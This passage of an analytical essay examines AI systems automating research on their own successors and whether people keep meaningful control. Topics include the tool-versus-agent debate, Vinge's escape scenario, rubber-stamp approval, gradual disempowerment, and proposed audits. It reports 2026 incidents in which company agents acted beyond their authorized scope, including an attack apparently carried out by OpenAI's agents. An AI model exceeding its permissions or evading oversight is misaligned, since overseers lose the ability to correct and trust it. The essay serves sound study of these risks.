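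METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and recommended a larger survey with more precise answers. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has since said it will let several outside organizations place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to employees'. This could make future figures easier to trust, but they may still be hard to interpret.

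### How much faster the research goes

A laboratory could also measure how much AI speeds up its research, regardless of how people and AI divide the work. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, who compared their output with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

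Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code raised researchers' output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that each researcher's output had at least doubled. He notes that others at METR disagree.

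In a simplified model, research output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to a power that represents its weight. If both weights are one half, an eightfold increase in code, with everything else unchanged, raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding's weight is only a quarter, the factor is 8^0.25, or about 1.7. Both results are too high if agents write longer code than people for the same job.

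When AI makes researchers more productive, progress speeds up by a smaller amount, because progress also depends on compute and on work AI doesn't help with. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

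In its Risk Report that August, Anthropic similarly concluded that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, also reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI in September.

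This finding is quite close to METR's later estimate of how much AI sped up the improvement of Anthropic's models, given the wide range around that estimate. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, but it attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its central estimate for the effect of AI itself is therefore slightly below a doubling. Globaia reports that METR used internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, all collected from August to October.

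### Tasks with a clear score

Tests give a better idea of which parts of the work machines can do. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, which must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

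This is a very large improvement in one part of research, but its size depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Anthropic advises readers to compare the models with each other and with the human researcher, and not to take the factor of 52 as a gain in real training.

Agents have achieved much less with code that people had already improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes between May 2024 and April 2026. Only four recent records credited AI systems. One of these replaced slow loops with faster library functions and saved about 1.2%. Another combined two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%.

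The best human contributions were more substantial. Through mathematical research within the project, people developed Muon, a new rule for adjusting the numbers in a network. It cut the training time by 21%, and the makers of several much larger language models have since adopted it. People also borrowed an arrangement of network layers from older work on image recognition, which saved another 8%. But many human records also came from fairly ordinary changes, such as adding a known technique or installing a newer version of the software.

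Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. The agent is a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the low branches. A person is slower and more expensive but can reach the whole tree. If q is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

q · e^(−aA − hH) + (1 − q) · e^(−hH)

where A and H are the amounts spent on agents and people, and a and h are the rates at which they find the apples they can reach. Only the first term depends on A, so no amount of spending on agents touches the high apples.

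To see how this works, suppose that 60% of the possible improvements to a program are within an agent's reach, and that for the same money the agent searches five times as fast as a person. With a = 1 and h = 0.2 for every $1,000, the model gives these results:

| Spending | Improvements found by agents alone | Improvements found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 38% | 18% |
| $3,000 | 57% | 45% |
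| $4,500 | 59% | 59% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 86% |

The agents are ahead at first but make almost no progress after $4,500. The best way to spend $10,000 is to put about $1,800 into agents and the rest into people. Together they find 90%, which is more than people find alone.

A more capable agent can find improvements that earlier agents could not, so each new model should bring another burst of easy improvements. AI would then cause a series of jumps, not a permanent increase in the speed of progress, unless each generation expands what the next can find by more than the previous one did. The jumps might not be visible in practice, because companies release models often and each human discovery can create new easy improvements. The basic model leaves this effect out.

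The model also explains how agents can make one training program 52 times as fast and save only about 1% on another. Anthropic's test starts with a program that has many easy improvements left, while the speedrun contributors had already made the easy improvements to theirs. The July experiment on NanoGPT, in which agents soon ran out of improvements but people did not, fits this pattern.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that AI agents in March 2026 could do up to about a week of professional work, and in another, about a month. Both estimates are loose, and newer models can probably do more. In either case, a second run of an agent adds less than the first because it mostly finds the same things.

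In another experiment that March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training of a small model. The agent worked for about two days on a single chip and trained a model for about five minutes after each change. It tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by about 11%. Karpathy, who had not found these changes himself, considered them real improvements but not groundbreaking research. They included small adjustments to existing settings and a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Changing the seed can raise a score by luck without improving the method.

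This kind of search works best when trials are quick and cheap. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to be good at improving the instructions and software around a language model. They expect agents to be less good at improving the main stage of training, where researchers may need a long and expensive run to learn whether a change works.

### Algorithms and chips

Some companies already use improvements that machines discovered. In June 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, had found a 23% speedup for a kernel used in training those models. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

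Google can save a lot of money this way, since 0.7% of a million chips is 7,000 chips. But a faster kernel only speeds up the calculation it performs. If that calculation took a twentieth of the training time, making it 23% faster would shorten training by about 1%. AlphaEvolve also needs people to provide a program and an automatic way to score each new version. So it can contribute to its own successor, as it did by speeding up Gemini's training, without deciding what kind of system the successor should be.

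Another system, TTT-Discover, improved a kernel for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. In January 2026 its version was more than 15% faster than the best human-written one. The engineers who set the task said its approach resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed.

Machines also help design the chips. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google has used the method for its own AI chips. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version of it in 2023 and found that older methods often did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the program's preliminary training and given it far too little compute.

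That dispute is about whether this program is better than other layout software, which engineers have used for decades. Even if Google is right, arranging the blocks is only one step in designing a chip. People had already decided what the chip should do and which blocks it needed.

### Longer research projects

An agent that improves a given program doesn't have to decide what would count as an interesting result. Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in an April 2026 project, where they proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with each other. The project studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

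The researchers measured how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80% on some test, a method that recovered half the gap would bring the strong model to 70%, even though it had learned from a supervisor that was often wrong. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 total hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

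The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a normal week. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which is good evidence that machines can both plan and carry out research, at least when their results are scored along the way.

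The results were less encouraging when experts judged the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two then-unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

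Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be unusually strict when judging work on their own question. But the contrast with Anthropic's project makes sense. When there is a reliable score, agents can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that raise it. A researcher with an open question also has to decide which evidence would answer it and when that evidence is convincing.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) investigates whether an agent benefits from building on its own earlier work. Coding agents wrote programs that let a simulated robot do seven tasks, such as stacking bowls and hanging up a mug. A program passed if the robot succeeded in at least 95 of 100 new arrangements of the objects with no safety failures. The main agent, Claude Code, wrote passing programs for four of the tasks. Each passing program cost less than $10 in AI use, or about $55 including failed attempts.

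When a first draft wasn't good enough, the researchers ran rounds in which the agent revised the existing program in one session and wrote a new one from scratch in another. The revised program was better in 26 of 34 rounds, and its success rate on arrangements the agent had not seen was 15 percentage points higher on average. The programs written from scratch varied widely, succeeding in 4 to 44 of 45 arrangements in one series. In three of the eight series, the best program written from scratch beat the best revision.

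Revising earlier work therefore made the agent more reliable without clearly allowing it to achieve more. A smaller follow-up suggested that most of the benefit came from keeping the old program and only a little from detailed feedback on its failures, although three series were too few to be sure. The language model behind the agent never changed, so the agent did not become a better programmer as the robot programs improved.

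A-Evolve-Training, which modestly improved a language model over four rounds, works on something closer to a successor. But improving the training of a model with 30 billion adjustable numbers is still a much smaller job than creating a leading model. Live Science reports that Duan and colleagues acknowledge such a process is pointless if each improvement costs more to find and test than it is worth.

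### What people still supply

People have handed more of the coding to AI than any other stage of AI design. Many at Anthropic think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Engineers still direct and review the coding, but their reviews have become a bottleneck because there is so much more code. Another copy of Claude now also checks every proposed change. Anthropic tested this automatic reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. An expert in Der Spiegel (2026) says that developers have to check the code line by line, because AI too often invents something that does not work.

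Agents also do much of the practical work around training runs. At Anthropic, a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The same work would normally have taken a person two or three days. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the regular sessions that several teams set up to help with failed experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. There is less public evidence about who chooses the training data.

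Testing is harder to divide between people and machines. Agents can run the tests and mark the answers, as they do when Anthropic measures how often Claude Code succeeds. But OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. They also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Releasing a model depends more on authority than ability, so a company could leave that decision to people even if machines did everything else. Choosing which ideas and results to pursue takes research judgement, and people still do it mainly because they are better at it.

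A lack of good judgement may not hold machines back for long. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never developed good judgement, each researcher could direct far more work than before. Anthropic also thinks AI systems may acquire judgement in time, as they have other abilities, but it admits that current training methods may not be enough.

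Anthropic has tested one small part of models' ability to choose the direction of a project. It collected 129 moments from real work with Claude at which a person had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the human choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

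These were all moments when the person had chosen badly, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well. The models' suggestions were better in only about 20% of those. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that did better than the person in 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would do better 42% of the time overall. The test also covers only the next step in a project somebody had already chosen, so it doesn't show whether Claude could have decided that the project was worth doing.

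## Can machines do the designing while people keep the decisions?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still choose research priorities and decide whether to train, pause or release a system. Defenders of the tool view expect people to keep making these decisions even if machines take over the rest of the work. But the machines' many smaller choices might settle the large decisions in advance, and people might go on approving designs they can no longer judge.

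### Large decisions and small choices

People can easily keep some decisions about a successor for themselves. They can set its purpose and budget, approve the main training run, decide who may use the finished model, and stop the project. These decisions are few, and a laboratory can enforce most of them without understanding the design. For example, it could set its computers to block any job above 100,000 chip-hours until two named employees had entered a code.

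The work also includes thousands of choices that nobody would put before a committee, such as which earlier results to trust, which texts to leave out of the data, how often to repeat an experiment and what to mention in the summary. Even a dozen yes-or-no choices allow 4,096 different designs. If a committee picks one of three finalists, whoever made the smaller choices has already rejected the other 4,093.

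These choices can decide the outcome even when no one is dishonest. Suppose a laboratory is comparing two designs. People can follow the reasoning of models built to design A fairly well, but not of those built to design B. The committee therefore decides to build A unless B scores at least 2 points higher in small trials. The designs are in fact equally good, and trial scores for each average 70, with a standard deviation of 2 points due to chance. B has more settings to adjust, so the agents run 30 trials of B and only three of A, and report the best score for each. On average, the best of three trials is about 71.7 and the best of 30 is about 74.1, a difference of 2.4 points. Under its own rule, the committee will approve B more often than not, even though B is no better and its models' reasoning is harder to follow.

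A fresh trial of each winner would probably expose the mistake, because both would score about 70 on average. But the committee would have to know to ask for one, and a different small choice might matter in the next project. The right to decide is therefore much more useful to people who have some independent information about the options. A separate team could choose the tests, for instance, though this would take time and staff.

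Some choices fall between these extremes. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* notes that laboratories must divide limited compute among competing lines of research. A researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to pay for the experiments. The essay treats this as office politics, much harder to automate than coding. If so, people may keep a good deal of influence over the direction of research, though they would still depend on machines for much of the evidence about which direction looks promising.

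### Karnofsky's tool AI

One way to leave decisions to people is to build machines that only give advice. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made an influential proposal of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He thought it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

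In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents start with the same calculation. The program uses its data to work out which action would do most to increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and lets the user decide what to do. Google Maps, for example, compares many routes and shows the best one, but the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, so they could leave out the instruction to act.

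He also answered the objection that a machine has to be an agent to improve itself. Engineers could run a process that improves a tool for a fixed number of rounds, or until it reaches a chosen level of ability, and then stops and delivers the new tool. If the program needed more data, it could output a list of what to collect, with reasons. People could give it more freedom once they had seen that certain requests were safe.

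Limiting the number of rounds in a series would let machines design their successors while people decided whether to begin each series. The limit matters a lot, because people decide on every successor if it is one round, but if it is 50, they see only one design in 50, and each of the other 49 has already influenced the next.

Critics replied that the display step hides much of the difficulty. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason may be a search through billions of positions, which no player could read. A program that recommended an unusual network design might have equally unreadable reasons. If its makers rewarded it for explanations that people found convincing, it might learn to produce convincing explanations rather than accurate ones. The critics also noted that much software already acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture because requiring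 the driver to approve every adjustment would only cause delay.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, makes a different objection. When somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the tool is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. The best plan may well be to let the tool do the work. In an AI laboratory, a tool asked how to build the next model might recommend that it run the experiments itself. The laboratory could refuse, but it would be rejecting the plan that the tool rated highest.

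### Why agents might win

The fullest reply to Karnofsky is Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will beat tools commercially and learn more.

The commercial argument is that customers want the outcome. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would often prefer a car that drives itself. Waiting for a person to decide also limits how much a better program can speed up the whole process. People may eventually make the results worse, too. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

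The less obvious argument is that a system often needs far less data to learn when it can choose what to look at next. Suppose the answer to a question is a point on a line one metre long, and each test shows whether the answer lies to the left or right of the place tested. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining stretch narrows the answer down to less than a millimetre in 10 tests. Testing at random places would take around a thousand tests for similar precision. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and met positions that the records did not contain.

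Gwern adds that an agent can always do what a tool does, by giving an answer and taking no other action. Agents should therefore perform at least as well as tools, if they have had enough experience to learn when not to act.

Defenders of tools answer that most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of text. Agents can use such a model, but the model doesn't have to be an agent. Drexler, who proposed dividing AI work into bounded services, also expects specialized tools to do well commercially. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places. Karnofsky conceded for the sake of argument that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and thought this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones.

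Events since then mostly support the commercial argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them, and OpenAI's agents now work more hours than its researchers. But an agent can take thousands of steps and still have to stop for permission at a few of them, so this trend does not show that people must give up every decision.

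The argument about speed also depends on how often people have to approve something. Suppose a laboratory takes 90 days to develop a model, including a two-day review before the main training run. Removing the review would make the project only about 2% faster, which is a weak reason to give it up. If machines cut the other 88 days of work to eight, the same review would take up a fifth of the project's time, and removing it would make the project 25% faster. The pressure to drop human decisions would therefore be modest at first and grow as machines sped up the other work.

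Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include choosing training examples, adjusting a network's settings and designing its layout. A program could do all of this inside a data centre without any power to release a model. The argument about learning is therefore a good reason to expect machines to make the small choices in designing a successor, but a much weaker reason to expect them to control its release. The two are still connected, because small design choices can determine larger decisions.

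Vinge thought that a machine of the kind Good imagined would not be anyone's tool, and he did not expect people to keep even the large decisions. He rejected Drexler's idea of confining such machines, and asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Each day would give the prisoner the equivalent of about 2,700 years to plan an escape. He also thought that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous versions without such rules.

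Vinge's point about competition is much the same as Gwern's. His prison example is less convincing, because extra time to think does not give the prisoner new information, and the captors control most of what the prisoner knows. Still, they have to let some answers out if they want the machine to be useful. Vinge was also writing about machines far beyond human ability. He thought people could still influence how the process begins, since they are the ones who start it.

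### Approving what nobody understands

People can lose control of a decision without a machine escaping or disobeying. They may keep the formal right to approve its work but lose the ability to judge it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls approval without comprehension "meaningless". It points out that people can supervise and approve the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic without having to understand it.

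They also quote staff at AI companies who describe this happening. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Although these are individuals' remarks rather than measurements, they come from people who do the work.

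Human approval can probably still be meaningful when the approver doesn't fully understand the design. A company director who cannot follow an engineer's calculations can still ask for a second opinion, check the engineer's record or reject the project as too expensive. Approval becomes a formality when all the approver's information depends on the system under review, or when the approver would say yes whatever the information showed.

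People do tend to accept a machine's suggestion, even when their own judgement or other evidence is better. This tendency is called automation bias, and Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025) summarize research on it in supplementary notes to *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?*. In one experiment, researchers deliberately gave radiologists wrong AI advice about mammograms, and even experienced radiologists became much less accurate. Workload, trust in the machine and the difficulty of the task all affect the strength of the bias. A review of 35 studies found that an AI system's explanations can make the bias worse if users do not think critically about them. This is a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, which relies on the tool to explain its advice.

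An experiment with planted errors shows what happens when the machine is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the machine is wrong. If a system is usually right, people who defer to it may do better on average than people who insist on their own judgement. That average matters less for decisions about successors, where one bad approval could affect every later model. But the bias can vary. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people checked a machine's work more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision.

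Relying on machines may also weaken the skills people need to check the machines' work. In randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with help understood the library less well, were worse at reading code and finding bugs, and were not significantly faster on average.

The best measurements of how code review changes as machines write more code come from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed code changes per engineer within a year. The company roughly reached the target after ten months, and by then it attributed about 90% of proposed changes to AI. Review changed considerably over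 the same period.

| Share of changes that received | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

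These percentages are shares of a growing total. For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People examined more code than before, commenting on about 65 of those 310 changes compared with about 39 of the first 100. But the amount of work needing review grew much faster, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

Code quality at the company did not obviously fall. Its engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Automated review may therefore have replaced human review quite well, or the problems may take longer to appear. The evidence also comes from a single company, chosen partly because it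 had unusually good conditions for using AI.

Other studies show a similar division of labour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written changes received no review, and that automated agents did much of the reviewing that took place. People often guided the agent instead of checking its code independently. But another study of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

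Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognize how serious it is, rather than by coverage. This fits Wiener's warning that an off switch is useful only to people who know in time that they should use it. A laboratory could leave most of its code unread and still have good control if it found serious faults before they affected the next model.

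### Losing influence without a takeover

The argument about nominal authority also applies to society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their civilization without any sudden jump in AI ability or any plot by machines to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" first gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human needs as well as they do. One is that people make deliberate choices, for example when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is that these systems cannot work without people. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60% of national income, and consumer spending for about 70%. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because other people can pay for it, and most of those people can pay because somebody needs their work.

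If AI systems did most of the work more cheaply, this second source of influence would weaken. Wages would fall as a share of income, and strikes would lose their force. A state that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which might make it harder for governments to protect people's position. Anyone who kept people in charge would tend to lose ground to competitors who did not.

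Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither result requires machines to design their successors, although cheaper and more capable successors would presumably bring both closer.

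Something similar could happen inside an AI laboratory. At present, its leaders need the cooperation of their researchers, who can object to a project, resign or alert the public. If machines did all the research, the leaders could go ahead without that cooperation. People would still make the decisions, but far fewer would have any say in them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this argument and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh. It notes that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. This assumption matters because a long pause in progress or a strong political reaction could give institutions time to adapt.

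Another objection is that labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, despite electricity, tractors and computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly every kind of thinking. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on AI eventually becoming that general. Pensioners have considerable political influence despite doing little paid work, but they live in states that depend on other citizens' work. Their example therefore does not show what would happen if hardly anybody's work were needed.

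Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could happen, but they do not measure how far it has gone. Their argument does give a reason to doubt that people will keep control of society as long as each AI system obeys its owner, because systems could follow their instructions perfectly and still leave most people with very little power.

### The record of 2026

In several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, their agents acted outside the scope that people had authorized. These cases count against the claim that an AI system will stay within its limits simply because it has no will of its own. They also show that people may learn of a problem late. In July, OpenAI took about a week after one attack ended to find that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

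People then used the powers that the tool view says they will keep. Cybernews reports that OpenAI quarantined the model involved in that incident and delayed the relevant training runs. After another incident in September, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for its most advanced systems while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

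Withholding a new model costs a company money and may help its competitors, so this was a real use of authority. OpenAI could make the decision because its tests had revealed the fault. That decision would have been much harder if the model had behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, or if staff had relied on the same model to run and interpret the tests.

These examples are also fairly easy cases for human control. The pauses were responses to visible incidents, and people still understood enough of the research to help repair the safeguards. It is uncertain whether a company would stop for a year, or stop when nothing had visibly gone wrong, and whether it could continue at all without its agents once its staff had lost the habit of doing the work themselves.

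A company that decides not to release a model may still use it internally. Bodkin and colleagues note that laboratories have used advanced models before releasing them, and that some of the recent incidents involved models the public could not use. Rules that apply only at public release would miss such cases. For the design of successors, the more important decision is when a new model may start working on the next one. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AI research automation for RAND, add that research agents can have the same access as trusted employees to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who gained control of such an agent could subtly influence later systems, even if people still approved every release.

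### Proposals for reserving decisions

The strictest rule comes from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. It would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and also assist. Requiring approval would leave the decision to people, and requiring assistance would also keep them involved in the design, so machines could not take it over completely. The rule does not specify how much help is enough, and a company might claim to comply by having an employee press a button.

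Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for policies that would work well whether AI research speeds up a lot or only a little. Laboratories do not yet report systematically on how much research they have automated. Such reports would give governments a chance to act before machines take over the design of their successors, but governments would still have to decide in advance what level of automation should lead to a response.

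Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies. This would give people outside management independent information, which the committee in the earlier example lacked. An evaluator with enough access could ask how many trials each design had received, and could tell the public if a company ignored a serious warning. But unless governments or the companies agree to more than access, evaluators can't veto a decision, and management still decides whether to continue.

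Bodkin and colleagues want such evaluators to be able to stop work that nobody understands. In their proposed "comprehension audits", independent experts choose a piece of research, study it and then question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must explain each important part of the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main choices. If they fail, they must pause that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until they can show they understand it.

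The auditors would only have to examine a sample of projects. If the staff did not understand a quarter of their projects, 17 audits chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of these, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99. If the staff did not understand only 5% of projects, it would take 90 audits. The auditors could need fewer audits if they concentrated on projects where people had left few comments or approved a lot of code very quickly.

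This would keep the small choices within people's understanding, even if machines made most of them, but people might still not understand the successor itself. The audits do not require researchers to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that well. A team could therefore pass with an excellent account of its training software and still be wrong about what the resulting model would do. The audits could also cause long delays. If machines began to produce designs that took experts months to understand, the company would have to wait for the experts or abandon the audits.

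Other proposals would slow the process so that people have more time to judge it. Bodkin and colleagues mention Amodei's suggestion of checkpoints based on what models can do. They also mention Lifland and colleagues' proposal to limit the compute for research on new capabilities and require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

Such a delay would directly slow the loop in which each model helps design the next. If it lasted three months, a laboratory would have that long to test a new model before it could influence its successor, and the previous model would do the research in the meantime. People would still have to decide what counts as AI research, since a model that fixes ordinary software may also fix the software that trains its successor. They would also need a way to check that other companies and countries were following the rule, because a developer that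 secretly ignored it could use each new model for research three months earlier than its competitors.
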